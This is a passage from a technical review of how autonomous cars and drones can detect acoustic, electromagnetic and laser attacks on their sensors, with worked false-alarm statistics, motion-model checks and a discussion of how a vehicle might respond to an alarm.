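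AD2 has no label for laser attacks, for example, so it would have to call a laser-struck picture clean or assign it to the wrong attack. Even detectors built for lasers make mistakes. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes one with an accuracy of over 90%, while *Laser Guard* (2025) reports filtering out about 70–75% of laser-altered street signs.

None of the attackers in the AD2 test knew about the detector. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten detectors of digital attacks. They argue that an adaptive attacker would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise and interference would make hard to produce.

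This argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants to control individual pixels with sound. It does not apply to the digital attack, where the attacker already controls individual pixels. It may not cover weaker blur either, because a weaker signal need not be more precise, though such blur may or may not still do harm. Sahu and colleagues did not test any adaptive attack.

### Potholes, rain and dirty lenses

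On a real road, most distorted pictures will have ordinary causes. Sahu and colleagues don't report the weather on either route, and they describe no test with natural blur or a dirty lens. We therefore have to infer how AD2 would handle these conditions from how it works.

A pothole is probably the worst case. It smears the picture just as the attack does, and all of AD2's training pictures with added blur carried the label "acoustic blur", so AD2 would probably raise a false alarm. A sharpness measure would almost certainly raise one too if the smear were strong enough.

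*Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) explains that a raindrop on the glass acts as an unwanted lens and blurs one part of the picture. Sound aimed at a camera's stabiliser blurs the whole picture, so measuring sharpness separately in each part should help to tell the two apart. Comparing cameras is less helpful, because an attack that reached only one camera would, like a raindrop, leave the neighbouring camera's view sharp.

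Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the picture while the street moves behind it. That would be a useful clue over several seconds, but AD2 compares frames only a twentieth of a second apart. Developers of driver-assistance systems already build separate detectors for dirty lenses, though *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) notes that data for this work has been scarce. A vehicle could run one of these detectors beside the attack classifier and treat attack alarms with more caution when the camera is dirty.

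*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds dirt, water blur and scratches to real driving images. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) released software that degrades camera images in 41 ways, each at four strengths, and labels every frame with the fault it added. As a first test, researchers could now run AD2 on such images and count how many it classifies as attacked, which would give a false-positive rate for each fault.

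The choice of faults would matter. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a check of this sort on small images with many natural distortions, including motion blur, snow and fog, but gives a result only for random noise, where its detector was right 96% of the time. That result doesn't show whether the detector could tell an attack from the blur caused by hitting a pothole.

If AD2 did mistake natural distortion for an attack, the obvious fix would be to add images with rain, dirt and motion blur to the clean training data. This should work for rain and dirt, which look different from the attacks. But adding motion blur would also teach the network to accept attacked images, because natural blur and blur caused by an attack can be identical. To tell them apart, the vehicle needs a measurement that doesn't come from the image.

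## What can hardware checks and models of vehicle motion add?

Checks on the sensor hardware can show how an attack got in, which blur or a mismatch with the video cannot. Models of vehicle motion can detect a false gyroscope reading within a few hundredths of a second, even in the dark, though the evidence comes mainly from drones. Each check detects only some kinds of attack, and almost all the tests were done on a bench, in a simulator or on a small drone.

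The obvious hardware defence is to fit spare gyroscopes and take a majority vote of their readings. This works when one chip breaks, but sound can reach every chip on the board, and identical chips resonate at the same frequency. If an attack disturbs two gyroscopes out of three, the vote rejects the healthy one. *VIMU* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated this case, among others, on a drone. Mixing different gyroscope models should help, since some don't resonate, but every extra chip costs money and takes up space.

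### Sampling one signal at two rates

A converter inside a gyroscope samples the voltage produced by the moving mass and turns it into numbers. A vibration too fast for the converter appears as a slower, false wave, as in the Poltergeist attack. The frequency of this false wave depends on the sampling rate, so *ADC-Bank* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) detects attacks by connecting several converters with different sampling rates to the same sensor.

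Suppose a sound makes the mass vibrate 1,000 times a second (the numbers are invented). One converter samples the voltage 300 times a second. The nearest multiple of 300 is 900, so its samples show a false wave at 1,000 − 900 = 100 cycles per second. A second converter samples 350 times a second. The nearest multiple of 350 is 1,050, so its false wave is at 50 cycles per second. If a real movement shakes the sensor 10 times a second, both converters sample fast enough to show the true frequency of 10. The detector accepts a frequency that all the converters agree on and raises an alarm when they differ.

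The false frequencies also help identify the real one. Below 1,500 cycles per second, only vibrations at 400, 1,000 and 1,100 would appear as 100 on the first converter and 50 on the second. A designer who knows roughly what frequency the chip resonates at can rule some of these out, then filter the false wave from the reading.

The team tested three models of gyroscope and one accelerometer on a bench. In one test, the slower of two ordinary converters turned the attack on the accelerometer into a false wave at 16 cycles per second. The team happened to be shaking the sensor at the same rate to imitate real movement, so with that converter alone the attack would have looked like genuine shaking. The faster converter showed the false wave at 106 cycles per second, which revealed the attack.

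Converters can also give matching readings by coincidence. In a gyroscope test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a single very fast recording to calculate what three converters would have shown. Two had the same false frequency, 300 cycles per second, and only the third, at 20 cycles per second, revealed the attack. A device with only the first two would have treated the tone as real motion. An attacker could look for such a match, but the team argues that converters' timing is too imprecise for anyone to maintain it for long, and that adding converters makes it rarer. The argument seems plausible, though they didn't test it.

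The detector would miss an attack that overloaded the sensor's amplifier and left a constant error in its readings, because it subtracts the constant part of the signal before comparing frequencies. The team considers this attack impractical because it needs extremely loud sound.

Rough roads could be a bigger problem for this check than clever attackers, because they could cause false alarms. A pothole jolts the sensor at many frequencies at once, and any too high for the slower converter would produce different false waves on each converter, just as an attack does. The team tested movement with a regular shake at one frequency, recorded it separately from the attacks, and reports no false-positive rate. A carmaker also couldn't easily add the check to an existing car, because digital sensors do the conversion inside the chip.

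This method can detect a tone that enters a gyroscope or an accelerometer before the converters. It can't detect a laser aimed at a camera, false points in a LiDAR scan, or electromagnetic interference that corrupts the numbers after conversion.

### Adding a compass or a microphone

A magnetometer, the electronic compass found in most phones, measures the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. When the phone turns, the field appears to rotate by the same angle in the opposite direction. If **m** is the field as the phone measures it and **ω** is the phone's rotation rate, then in a steady field:

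rate of change of **m** = −**ω** × **m**

where × is the vector cross product. A detector can put the gyroscope's reading into the right-hand side and compare the result with how the compass reading actually changes. Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2020), in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, built such a detector for four models of smartphone and a small sensor board. It works because sound that disturbs the gyroscope leaves the compass alone, so the attacker would need a second, magnetic attack that matched the first.

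They also built a simpler detector that learns what normal gyroscope readings look like. It can catch readings that an attack has scrambled, but an attacker who can set the gyroscope's output could replay a recording of genuine movement, and every value would look normal. The compass comparison can also catch a replay, because the compass won't show the same movement, though the comparison includes the noise of both sensors.

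A false turn of 0.5 radians per second makes the gyroscope and compass disagree by about 1 degree after one video frame and 14 degrees after half a second. If the compass normally wavers by 2 or 3 degrees, the attack should stand out within a few tenths of a second. This check is slower than comparing the gyroscope with a clear video image, but darkness and blur don't affect it.

The method suits a phone better than a car. The equation assumes a steady magnetic field, but iron beams and electric motors distort the field around them. A phone stays in the same distorted field while its user stands still, whereas a car drives past steel bridges and lorries. Each one could swing the compass while the gyroscope correctly shows no turn, causing a false alarm. The check also can't detect a false rotation about the direction of the field, since a real one wouldn't change the compass reading. In northern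 Europe the field points steeply into the ground, so a left or right turn changes only the reading of its smaller, horizontal part.

A microphone beside an inertial sensor could detect the attack directly by picking up sound at the sensor's resonant frequency, an idea Zhang, Wang and colleagues credit to two earlier research groups. Unlike the compass, the microphone doesn't need a false turn to build up first.

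But a microphone that reacted to volume alone would raise constant false alarms, because ordinary sounds as loud as Ji and colleagues' attack barely affected their sensor. The microphone has to pick up the specific frequencies that disturb that particular gyroscope chip, some of which may be above human hearing. Squealing brakes or another car's ultrasonic parking sensors could still set it off.

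The microphone would probably be most useful for checking alarms from other detectors. If the gyroscope readings don't match the video, the cause could be a timing error, a pothole or an attack. A sustained tone at the chip's resonant frequency makes an attack much more likely. An attack is still possible without a tone, because vibration could reach the chip through the bodywork, and electromagnetic and laser attacks on other sensors make no sound the microphone could detect.

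### Pixels that should stay dark

Many camera sensors have a strip of pixels under an opaque cover. The camera uses them to measure the signal that pixels produce in darkness, mainly because of heat, and subtracts it from the rest of the picture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use the same pixels to detect electromagnetic attacks. Since the covered pixels receive no light, they aren't affected by changes in lighting, texture or movement, which could mislead the team's image classifier.

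Each row of the picture includes a few shielded pixels, whose values travel down the same cable as the rest of the row, so interference on the cable should disturb them too. The standard deviation of the shielded pixels in each image averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 under attack. The average value of the brightest pixel rose from about 50 to about 680.

The detector calculates the standard deviation for each frame and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. On a Raspberry Pi, this takes about 0.14 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 200 milliseconds for the team's neural network. The team tested four commercial image sensors and set the threshold for each at the point where the share of attacks missed equalled the false-positive rate.

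| Image sensor | Shielded pixels per row | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 4 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

These rates may be slightly optimistic because the team set and tested each threshold on the same images. They are also per frame, so at 30 frames per second, a false-positive rate of 0.9% means a false alarm about every four seconds, and 4.2% means more than one per second.

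A designer could suppress most of these false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. Zhang, Yang and colleagues calculate that at a rate of 2.7%, the chance of 30 consecutive false alarms is about 10⁻⁴⁷, as is the chance of missing an attack in 30 consecutive frames. But this calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. An attack too weak to trigger the alarm in one frame will probably be too weak in the next, and a noisy sensor will still be noisy a thirtieth of a second later. The real chances must be far higher, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

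The method's "provable security guarantee" depends on a similar assumption about rows. Suppose normal noise has a probability *N*(*x*) of staying at or below a value *x*, and the attack adds δ to the shielded pixels. The attack escapes detection in one row if the noise is no greater than the threshold θ minus δ. If the attack affects *r* rows and the rows are independent, the probability that it escapes in all of them is:

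*N*(θ − δ)^*r*

If a weak attack has a 99% chance of escaping detection in each row, it has only a 0.7% chance of escaping in all 500 rows, because the detector can catch it in any one of them. But if the noise in different rows rises and falls together, the extra rows add little, and the attack's chance of escaping could stay close to 99%.

The multiplication also applies to false alarms. The OV5647 has 1,944 rows. If each attack-free row had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold and the rows were independent, 86% of attack-free frames would raise an alarm. The designer would have to raise the threshold to prevent this, which would give a weak attack more room. (The printed formula for choosing the threshold also appears to contain a slip, since it would put nearly all normal noise above the threshold.)

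The guarantee depends on two further assumptions, that interference raises the pixel values and that it reaches the shielded pixels whenever it reaches the picture. Both fit the interference in the experiments, which lasted between a fifth of a frame and a whole frame. The team did not test an attacker who tried to avoid the shielded pixels.

The experiments used ordinary pixels covered with opaque material instead of genuine shielded pixels, because most manufacturers don't give users access to the shielded ones. The covered pixels should be a good substitute, as the two kinds differ only in the cover. The antenna was at most 20 centimetres from the sensor, and at that distance the attack no longer caused visible stripes or measurably changed the covered pixels. Heating the sensor from 14 to 50 °C made little difference, but a camera behind a windscreen can get hotter than that.

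A carmaker would need the sensor's manufacturer to release the pixel values or run the check in the camera's own software. The team reports that a leading manufacturer confirmed this is feasible.

Shielded pixels can't detect acoustic blur, because blur spreads light across the picture and these pixels receive none. A camera could therefore pass this check on every frame while sound disturbs its stabiliser and blurs the image enough to hide pedestrians. A laser aimed at the lens should also leave the shielded pixels dark, so the check would probably miss that too.

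### Predicting motion from the controls

A motion model uses the laws of physics and the commands a vehicle has received to predict how the vehicle should move. The detector compares that prediction with the sensor reading.

A drone with four rotors turns by running some of them faster than others. If the rotors on the left speed up, they push the left side upwards and the drone rolls to the right. The roll's acceleration is the torque, or twisting force, divided by the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the drone resists turning. Wang and colleagues measured a moment of inertia of 0.0517 kg·m² about the roll axis of their real drone. If that drone starts from rest and the rotors apply a torque of 0.1 newton-metres for a tenth of a second, it should then be rolling at about 0.19 radians per second. If the gyroscope reads 0.79, the residual, or difference, is 0.60.

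The earliest detectors of this kind for drones used linear models, in which doubling a command doubles the predicted response. But a real rotor's thrust grows roughly with the square of its speed. In 2020, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues published SAVIOR, which combined a more realistic, nonlinear model with CUSUM. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt SAVIOR for their own simulator, it caught all their realistic satellite-navigation attacks, though it took 7 to 9 seconds. Two older detectors with linear models did badly on the same attacks.

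SAVIOR's model leaves out some of the power that a drone loses in its battery and motors. VIMU adds these losses and a better estimate of air resistance. To detect small, persistent errors, it also runs a moving average of the residual alongside CUSUM. A gyroscope on a vibrating drone is so noisy that CUSUM needs a high threshold, which a weak attack may not reach. Averaging reduces the noise. If the noise alternates between +0.20 and −0.20 and the attack adds 0.05, the residuals are 0.25, −0.15, 0.25 and −0.15, and their average is the attack's 0.05. VIMU also caps each residual before averaging so that one extreme reading can't dominate.

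The model's errors build up, so it needs regular corrections from the sensors. An attacker's false gyroscope reading could therefore correct the prediction in the wrong direction and shrink the residual. PhyScout has a similar weakness because it relies on a motion estimate that may already include the false reading. VIMU holds each gyroscope reading for half a second before using it to correct the prediction. If the alarm sounds in that time, the software discards the held readings. The delay makes the prediction slightly less accurate, so Wang and colleagues keep a second prediction, corrected without the delay, to catch large attacks quickly.

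The simulator tests included 50 missions for each combination of attack and detector. VIMU caught most attacks that added 0.04 or 0.06 radians per second to the gyroscope's readings, and all the detectors caught every attack that added 0.3. When an oscillating attack matched the greatest strength earlier researchers had measured, VIMU raised an alarm within one sensor reading, or 4 milliseconds.

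Wang and colleagues then added 0.60 radians per second to all three gyroscopes of a real drone while it hovered. VIMU raised the alarm after about 20 milliseconds. A version that used only CUSUM, which had caught every attack of half that size in the simulator, failed to react within a second. They attributed the difference to noisier data from the real sensors. Simulator results for small attacks are therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a real vehicle.

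VIMU raised no false alarm when the real drone flew the same mission without an attack, but one mission is far too little data to estimate a false-positive rate. In the simulator, the team classed each flight only by whether it had a false alarm, so ten false alarms from one sensor on one flight would count the same as one.

### Measuring the rotors instead of trusting the commands

VIMU assumes that the motors run as commanded, so a damaged propeller could look like a false gyroscope reading. In *MARS*, Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a small speed sensor to each rotor. Their software calculates the torque from the measured speeds and combines it with the drone's position, velocity and compass heading to estimate how the drone is tilted and turning. This estimate doesn't use the IMU, so an attack on the IMU can't corrupt it.

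To see how much this independence helps, they compared MARS with a CUSUM detector whose reference came from the autopilot's ordinary estimate, which does use the IMU. These are the average detection delays in seconds.

| Attack on the IMU | Ordinary estimate, simulator | MARS, simulator | MARS, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating false reading | 0.634 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| Oscillation in one direction only | 0.176 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
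| Oscillation with one half flipped | 0.079 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Reading stuck at the sensor's limit | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

MARS was more than 25 times faster on the first attack. In the last attack, the reading was so extreme that the choice of reference hardly mattered. At a false-positive rate of 1%, MARS detected 99.8% of the oscillating attack, compared with 93.7% for the detector that used the ordinary estimate.

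That 1% false alarm rate is less impressive than it sounds. Meng and colleagues count individual data points, and the sensors supply 250 readings a second. If the rate is also per reading, it averages 2.5 false alarms a second, though they would probably come in bursts. The attack-free data also cover at most 13 minutes.

The team disturbed every axis of the gyroscope and accelerometer at once, at full strength, because they wanted the worst case for keeping a drone in the air. Such attacks are the easiest to detect. The team also tested attacks that grew in steps or gradually, and report that MARS still did better than the other detectors.

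In the main indoor tests, a motion-capture system in the room tracked their real drone and supplied its position and heading in place of satellite navigation and a compass. Such systems are far more accurate than satellite navigation. The attacks were false numbers that software added to the sensor readings, as in VIMU's tests, so neither study shows what real sound would do.

MARS works best when the drone is hovering, because it calculates torque without a gyroscope by ignoring several forces that become important when the drone turns or accelerates hard. Gusts can affect any of these models, since they move the drone without a command. If the model can't account for the wind, the residual rises even though every sensor is working.

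Motion models can detect false readings from any sensor whose output they predict, whether the cause is sound, electromagnetic interference or a broken chip, but they can't tell these causes apart. They can't detect coloured stripes, laser glare or forged LiDAR points, because they don't predict what the camera or LiDAR should record. If the detector monitors the flight controller's IMU, it may miss an attack on a separate gyroscope in the camera's stabiliser.

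### What would change for a car

Published tests on ground vehicles are fewer. *SpecGuard* (2024) includes a gyroscope attack on a small real rover as part of a study of recovery, but a rover at low speed is very different from a car on a motorway.

In some ways a car is easier to model than a drone, because the tyres usually keep it going where the wheels point. At moderate speeds:

rotation rate ≈ speed × steering angle ÷ wheelbase

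where the steering angle is that of the front wheels in radians, and the wheelbase is the distance between the front and rear axles. A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) with its wheels turned by 1 degree should rotate at about 0.09 radians per second. If the gyroscope reads 0.59, the residual is 0.50.

Wheel speed sensors can also serve the same purpose as MARS's rotor sensors. In a bend, the outer wheels travel further than the inner ones. If the rear wheels are 1.6 metres apart, a turn of 0.5 radians per second makes their speeds differ by 0.8 metres per second, or about 6% at 50 km/h. Cars with anti-lock brakes already measure the speed of each wheel, so this check may need only software.

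A car's detector can also be less sensitive than a drone's. Drone researchers worry about errors as small as 0.06 radians per second because they can make a drone lose control. If a car's gyroscope falsely reported a roll of that size to a stabilised camera, a point 500 pixels from the centre of the picture would blur by only 0.6 pixels during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. A car also doesn't need a gyroscope to stay upright, whereas Meng and colleagues' simulated drones crashed within one to three seconds when a defence failed. The car's detector could therefore average its readings for longer to reduce false alarms, although a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in half a second.

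The simple model fails when the tyres slip. Suppose a car starts to spin on ice at 0.5 radians per second while its front wheels point straight ahead. The gyroscope correctly measures the spin, but the model predicts no turn, so the detector raises a false alarm. Ignoring the gyroscope would be dangerous, because electronic stability control relies on it to stop the skid. A usable detector would need to recognise slipping tyres, perhaps by checking whether the wheel speeds are still consistent with each other or whether the accelerometer also registers the skid.

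Steering predicts turns to the left and right, but a pothole can roll the car sideways or pitch it forwards without any command. A false gyroscope reading in these directions can also make a stabiliser blur the picture. A sudden roll of 0.5 radians per second would look suspicious on a smooth road but could easily be real on a rough one, so the detector would have to check it against something that measures the road's effect on the car, such as the camera's own view or sensors in the suspension.

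## How many false alarms would a vehicle face, and what would they cost?

Researchers usually count false alarms per frame, per tracked object or per test flight, but a passenger would care about the number per hour. A rate that looks tiny per frame can mean more than a hundred false alarms an hour. The harm depends on how the car responds. Logging a false alarm does almost no harm, but a driverless car that stops in its lane can delay an ambulance.

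### From frames to hours

A detector that makes 30 decisions a second makes 108,000 an hour. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 108 false alarms an hour, or one every 33 seconds, on average.

A detector could reduce false alarms by waiting until it has flagged three frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. At 108,000 frames an hour, that would be about one false alarm in 9,000 hours, or 25 years of driving for an hour a day.

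But errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, as with the shielded-pixel check. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%, and after one false alarm the next frame has a probability *q* of raising another. The false alarms then come in runs, and 108 × (1 − *q*) × *q*² runs per hour last at least three frames.

| Chance that the next frame is also a false alarm | Runs of three frames or more |
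|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | One in about 9,000 hours |
| 10% | About one an hour |
| 50% | 13 or 14 an hour |
| 90% | About 9 an hour |
| 99% | About one an hour, lasting over three seconds |

Even a weak correlation between neighbouring frames removes nearly all of the benefit of waiting, and on a real road the correlation is likely to be strong. Fog can hide, for minutes at a time, the corners that visual odometry needs. A rough surface jolts the gyroscope for as long as it lasts, and a tunnel darkens the picture until the car comes out. Waiting works well against isolated sensor noise but does little about these longer disturbances. To wait out a 20-second tunnel, the detector would have to require 600 alarmed frames in a row, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 280 metres in that time.

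Complaints about unnecessary braking cluster in the same way. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent four years investigating Teslas that slowed down for no visible reason. Many drivers described bright sun and shadows on the road, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Owners also complained that their cars could do this several times in one drive, InsideEVs reported. Those cars weren't running attack detectors, but a detector that depends on the camera could easily raise no false alarms on most journeys and a dozen on a few.

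A designer could raise the detection threshold whenever the car senses fog or a bad road surface. That would reduce false alarms, but an attacker could then wait for those conditions, when attacks would be harder to detect.

### How much clean driving would prove a low rate?

AD2, the image classifier that Sahu and colleagues tested in a simulator, raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, but its true false-positive rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n* (the rule of three). At any higher rate, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one false alarm.

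For 1,780 samples, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.17% on the false alarm rate. The simulator ran at 20 frames a second, or 72,000 an hour, so AD2's perfect score is consistent with false alarms on up to about 120 frames an hour. The true number may be far lower, or even zero.

Only 445 of the 1,780 samples that Sahu and colleagues used appear to represent ordinary driving, in which both of the moments that AD2 compares are clean. With 445 samples, the upper limit rises to 0.67%, or false alarms on about 485 frames an hour. These samples also aren't independent, because they came from one short drive.

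False alarms are better counted per hour of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without any. That would take a laboratory with one car a long time, but Waymo's driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) could together drive 3,000 hours in 40 minutes. An operator could record the detector's alarms without letting them affect the driving. It would have to spread the hours over different cities and seasons, because a test on one sunny afternoon wouldn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms in fog.

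### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 90% of attacked clips and 2% of attack-free ones, and that one clip in 10,000 contains an attack. In a million clips, 100 contain an attack, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 19,998 false alarms on the other 999,900 clips. So 90 of the 20,088 alarms, or 0.45%, are real.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any rates. If *T* is the true-positive rate, *F* the false-positive rate and *p* the share of clips that contain an attack:

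share of alarms that are real = *Tp* ÷ (*Tp* + *F*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, false alarms outnumber real ones unless *F* is even smaller. The figure of one attacked clip in 10,000 is invented, and real attacks on road vehicles are presumably far rarer.

Laboratory tests hide this effect because researchers include so many attacks. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) blinded a small test car's depth camera with a laser and trained seven classifiers to detect the attack. 80% of the best classifier's alarms were real, but 49% of the samples were attacks, and the published figures imply a false alarm on about 22% of the normal samples. If one sample in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.4% of the same classifier's alarms would be real.

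The paper also reports a much better result on one part of the data, with false alarms on 155 of 3,893 normal samples (4%) and no missed attacks. Even at that rate, if one in 1,000 samples were an attack, only 2.5% of alarms would be real. The result also needs checking, because 78% of the samples in that part were attacks, although the paper describes splitting the data so that each part had the same share of attacks as the whole.

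A second check helps a great deal if its false alarms have different causes from the first's. In the example with clips, an alarm is 45 times as likely during an attack as without one (90% ÷ 2%), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 45, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 to 222. If a second, independent check that is equally good also raises an alarm, the odds rise to about 1 to 5. If a third such check does too, they rise to about 9 to 1.

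Many of the available checks aren't independent. A pothole blurs the picture and jolts the gyroscope, so a sharpness measure and a visual-inertial comparison could easily raise false alarms together. Either check would be better paired with a microphone tuned to the gyroscope's resonant frequency.

### Setting the threshold from clean driving

Carmakers have plenty of attack-free driving data and hardly any recordings of attacks, so it is natural to set the threshold from the attack-free data. A University of Texas at Austin team does this for attacks on satellite navigation in *GNSS Spoofing Detection* (GPS World, 2023). Their detector calculates a number that grows when the satellite signals don't fit the position predicted with the help of an IMU. The team set the threshold at the largest value found across a set of recorded drives with no attack, and describes the result as a false alarm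 probability of zero.

The false alarm probability is zero only for those recordings. Suppose they cover *n* independent stretches of road, and a car then drives *n* more stretches of the same kind. The largest value across all 2*n* stretches is equally likely to come from the old ones or the new ones, so there is a 50% chance that the car raises at least one false alarm on the new stretches.

That calculation assumes that the new roads resemble the old ones, but the Texas team found that they may not. Tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals, so the number reached much higher values in deep urban streets than in more open ones, and the team set a separate threshold for each. Using the open-street threshold among tall buildings would cause more false alarms, while using the deep-urban threshold elsewhere would make attacks harder to detect.

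A car could switch between the two using a map, but it would need to know where it is. If it relied on satellite navigation for that, an attacker who moved the reported position into the city centre would also raise the threshold. The car would have to recognise its surroundings from its cameras or LiDAR instead. (The team sorted the recordings by hand, so the problem didn't arise.)

They also compared two grades of IMU, and the cheaper one generally gave lower values. This is because the software allows for more error in a poor sensor's predictions, so false satellite data is more likely to fall within the range it accepts. Few false alarms may therefore mean only that the detector isn't sensitive.

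A designer can also choose a lower threshold that a fixed share of clean samples will exceed. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* tested this on recorded drives with simulated attacks on a LiDAR and two cameras. With the threshold set at the highest value from clean samples, the method caught 99.46% of attacks. Lowering the threshold so that 1% of clean samples exceeded it raised the detection rate by less than half a percentage point, to 99.89%. At ten frames a second, the lower threshold would cause false alarms on 360 clean frames an hour.

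### What should the car do after an alarm?

A car has roughly five options.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Benefit if the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Storage, and someone's time to review it | Evidence for later, but no protection now |
| Distrust one sensor | Less information for driving | Removes the false data, if the car picks the right sensor |
| Slow down | Delay, and some risk of a rear-end collision | More time to react, and a gentler crash |
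| Hand over to a person | An interruption, or a wait | A fresh judgement, if the person is ready |
| Stop | A blocked lane and stranded passengers | No further driving on false data |

At the previous example's odds of 1 to 222, a car that stops at every alarm makes about 222 needless stops for every real attack. Stopping is worth it only if ignoring a real attack would do more than 222 times as much harm as a needless stop. That could well be true if the attack hides a pedestrian and the car can pull into an empty lay-by. It is much less likely on a motorway, where a needless stop could kill someone.

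**Logging** every alarm would be little burden, and the law in many countries already pushes carmakers toward it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires carmakers to show, before a new type of vehicle is approved, that it can detect and prevent cyber-attacks. The vehicle must also provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks. Carmakers must keep monitoring vehicles after registration and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year.

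The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect. Its example of manipulation is a magnet that disrupts a gearbox sensor, which resembles signal injection, but it gives no example that uses sound. Its suggested defences include "correlating the data from different sources of information", which is what a visual-inertial detector does. But the technical requirements set neither a minimum true-positive rate nor a maximum false-positive rate. A carmaker could apparently meet them with a detector that misses most acoustic attacks, or with one that repeatedly logs potholes as attacks. The amendments that GlobalAutoRegs lists for early 2026 deal with other matters, such as vehicles converted after approval.

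**Distrusting a sensor** can disrupt driving almost as little. If a car suspects its camera's gyroscope, it could switch off image stabilisation and accept a little ordinary shake, so that the false reading no longer moves the picture. Tsai and colleagues tried a related response to software tampering on their test car. When someone altered the object detector's files, the car switched to a trusted backup copy instead of making an emergency stop. It noticed the change within 0.03 seconds and later halted correctly at a stop sign. A backup copy wouldn't help against signal injection, because it would receive the same false data.

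**Slowing down** often seems to be harmless, judging by the Tesla investigation, which covered 695,000 cars and 25,900 reports. A car at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, but noted that closing it did not rule out a defect. Reports had fallen to three in the first half of that year, after software updates in 2022. NHTSA also saw some signs in Tesla's data that the behaviour coincided with the company's 2021 switch from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone, which removed a way of checking the camera data.

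In 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,000 vehicles because their front-camera software could apply the emergency brakes too early (NTD, *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation*). Consumer Reports (2026) counted 376 reports, including four crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, and four injuries. NHTSA said of a similar problem in Hondas that unintended emergency braking can make a collision more likely (Insurance Journal, 2024).

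That is about one crash per 94 reports for Hyundai and none in 25,900 reports for Tesla. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people are more likely to report a crash than an incident that only frightened them. But the difference is what you'd expect, because a moderate loss of speed gives the driver behind more time to react than an emergency stop does. The Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi. An attack detector that slows the car should therefore brake gently, and perhaps check the distance to the vehicle behind.

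**Handing over to a person** works for one car but fails when hundreds have the same problem. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. Waymo says its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. But the power failure also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns about robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff.

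SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, counted over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes that day. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, including an ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of traffic lights that were out. Nobody had attacked the cars, but a thunderstorm or a new kind of road surface could similarly set off the same false alarm across a fleet.

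Even isolated needless stops add up across a fleet. If each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles drove ten hours a day and made one needless stop per 1,000 hours, the fleet would make about 45 a day. At one per 9,000 hours, the rate expected if errors were independent, it would make about five a day.

Regulators are starting to count such events. California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Emergency officials can also order a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes, but a car that has shut itself down after an alarm can't leave.

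### When the attacker wants the alarm

An attacker who wants to strand a car or block a street may set off the attack detector on purpose. This is easier than hiding a pedestrian, because the false reading only has to pass the alarm threshold and doesn't have to mislead the object detector or look natural. If the car stops after every alarm, the attacker can use false alarms to stop it remotely.

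Such an alarm is a true positive, because there really is an attack, so lowering the false-positive rate doesn't solve the problem. A more sensitive detector makes it worse by reacting to weaker signals. The UN regulation requires carmakers to detect and recover from denial-of-service attacks, which disable a system rather than take control of it. But its examples are floods of digital messages and blocked communications, and a carmaker could prepare for all of those without considering sound.

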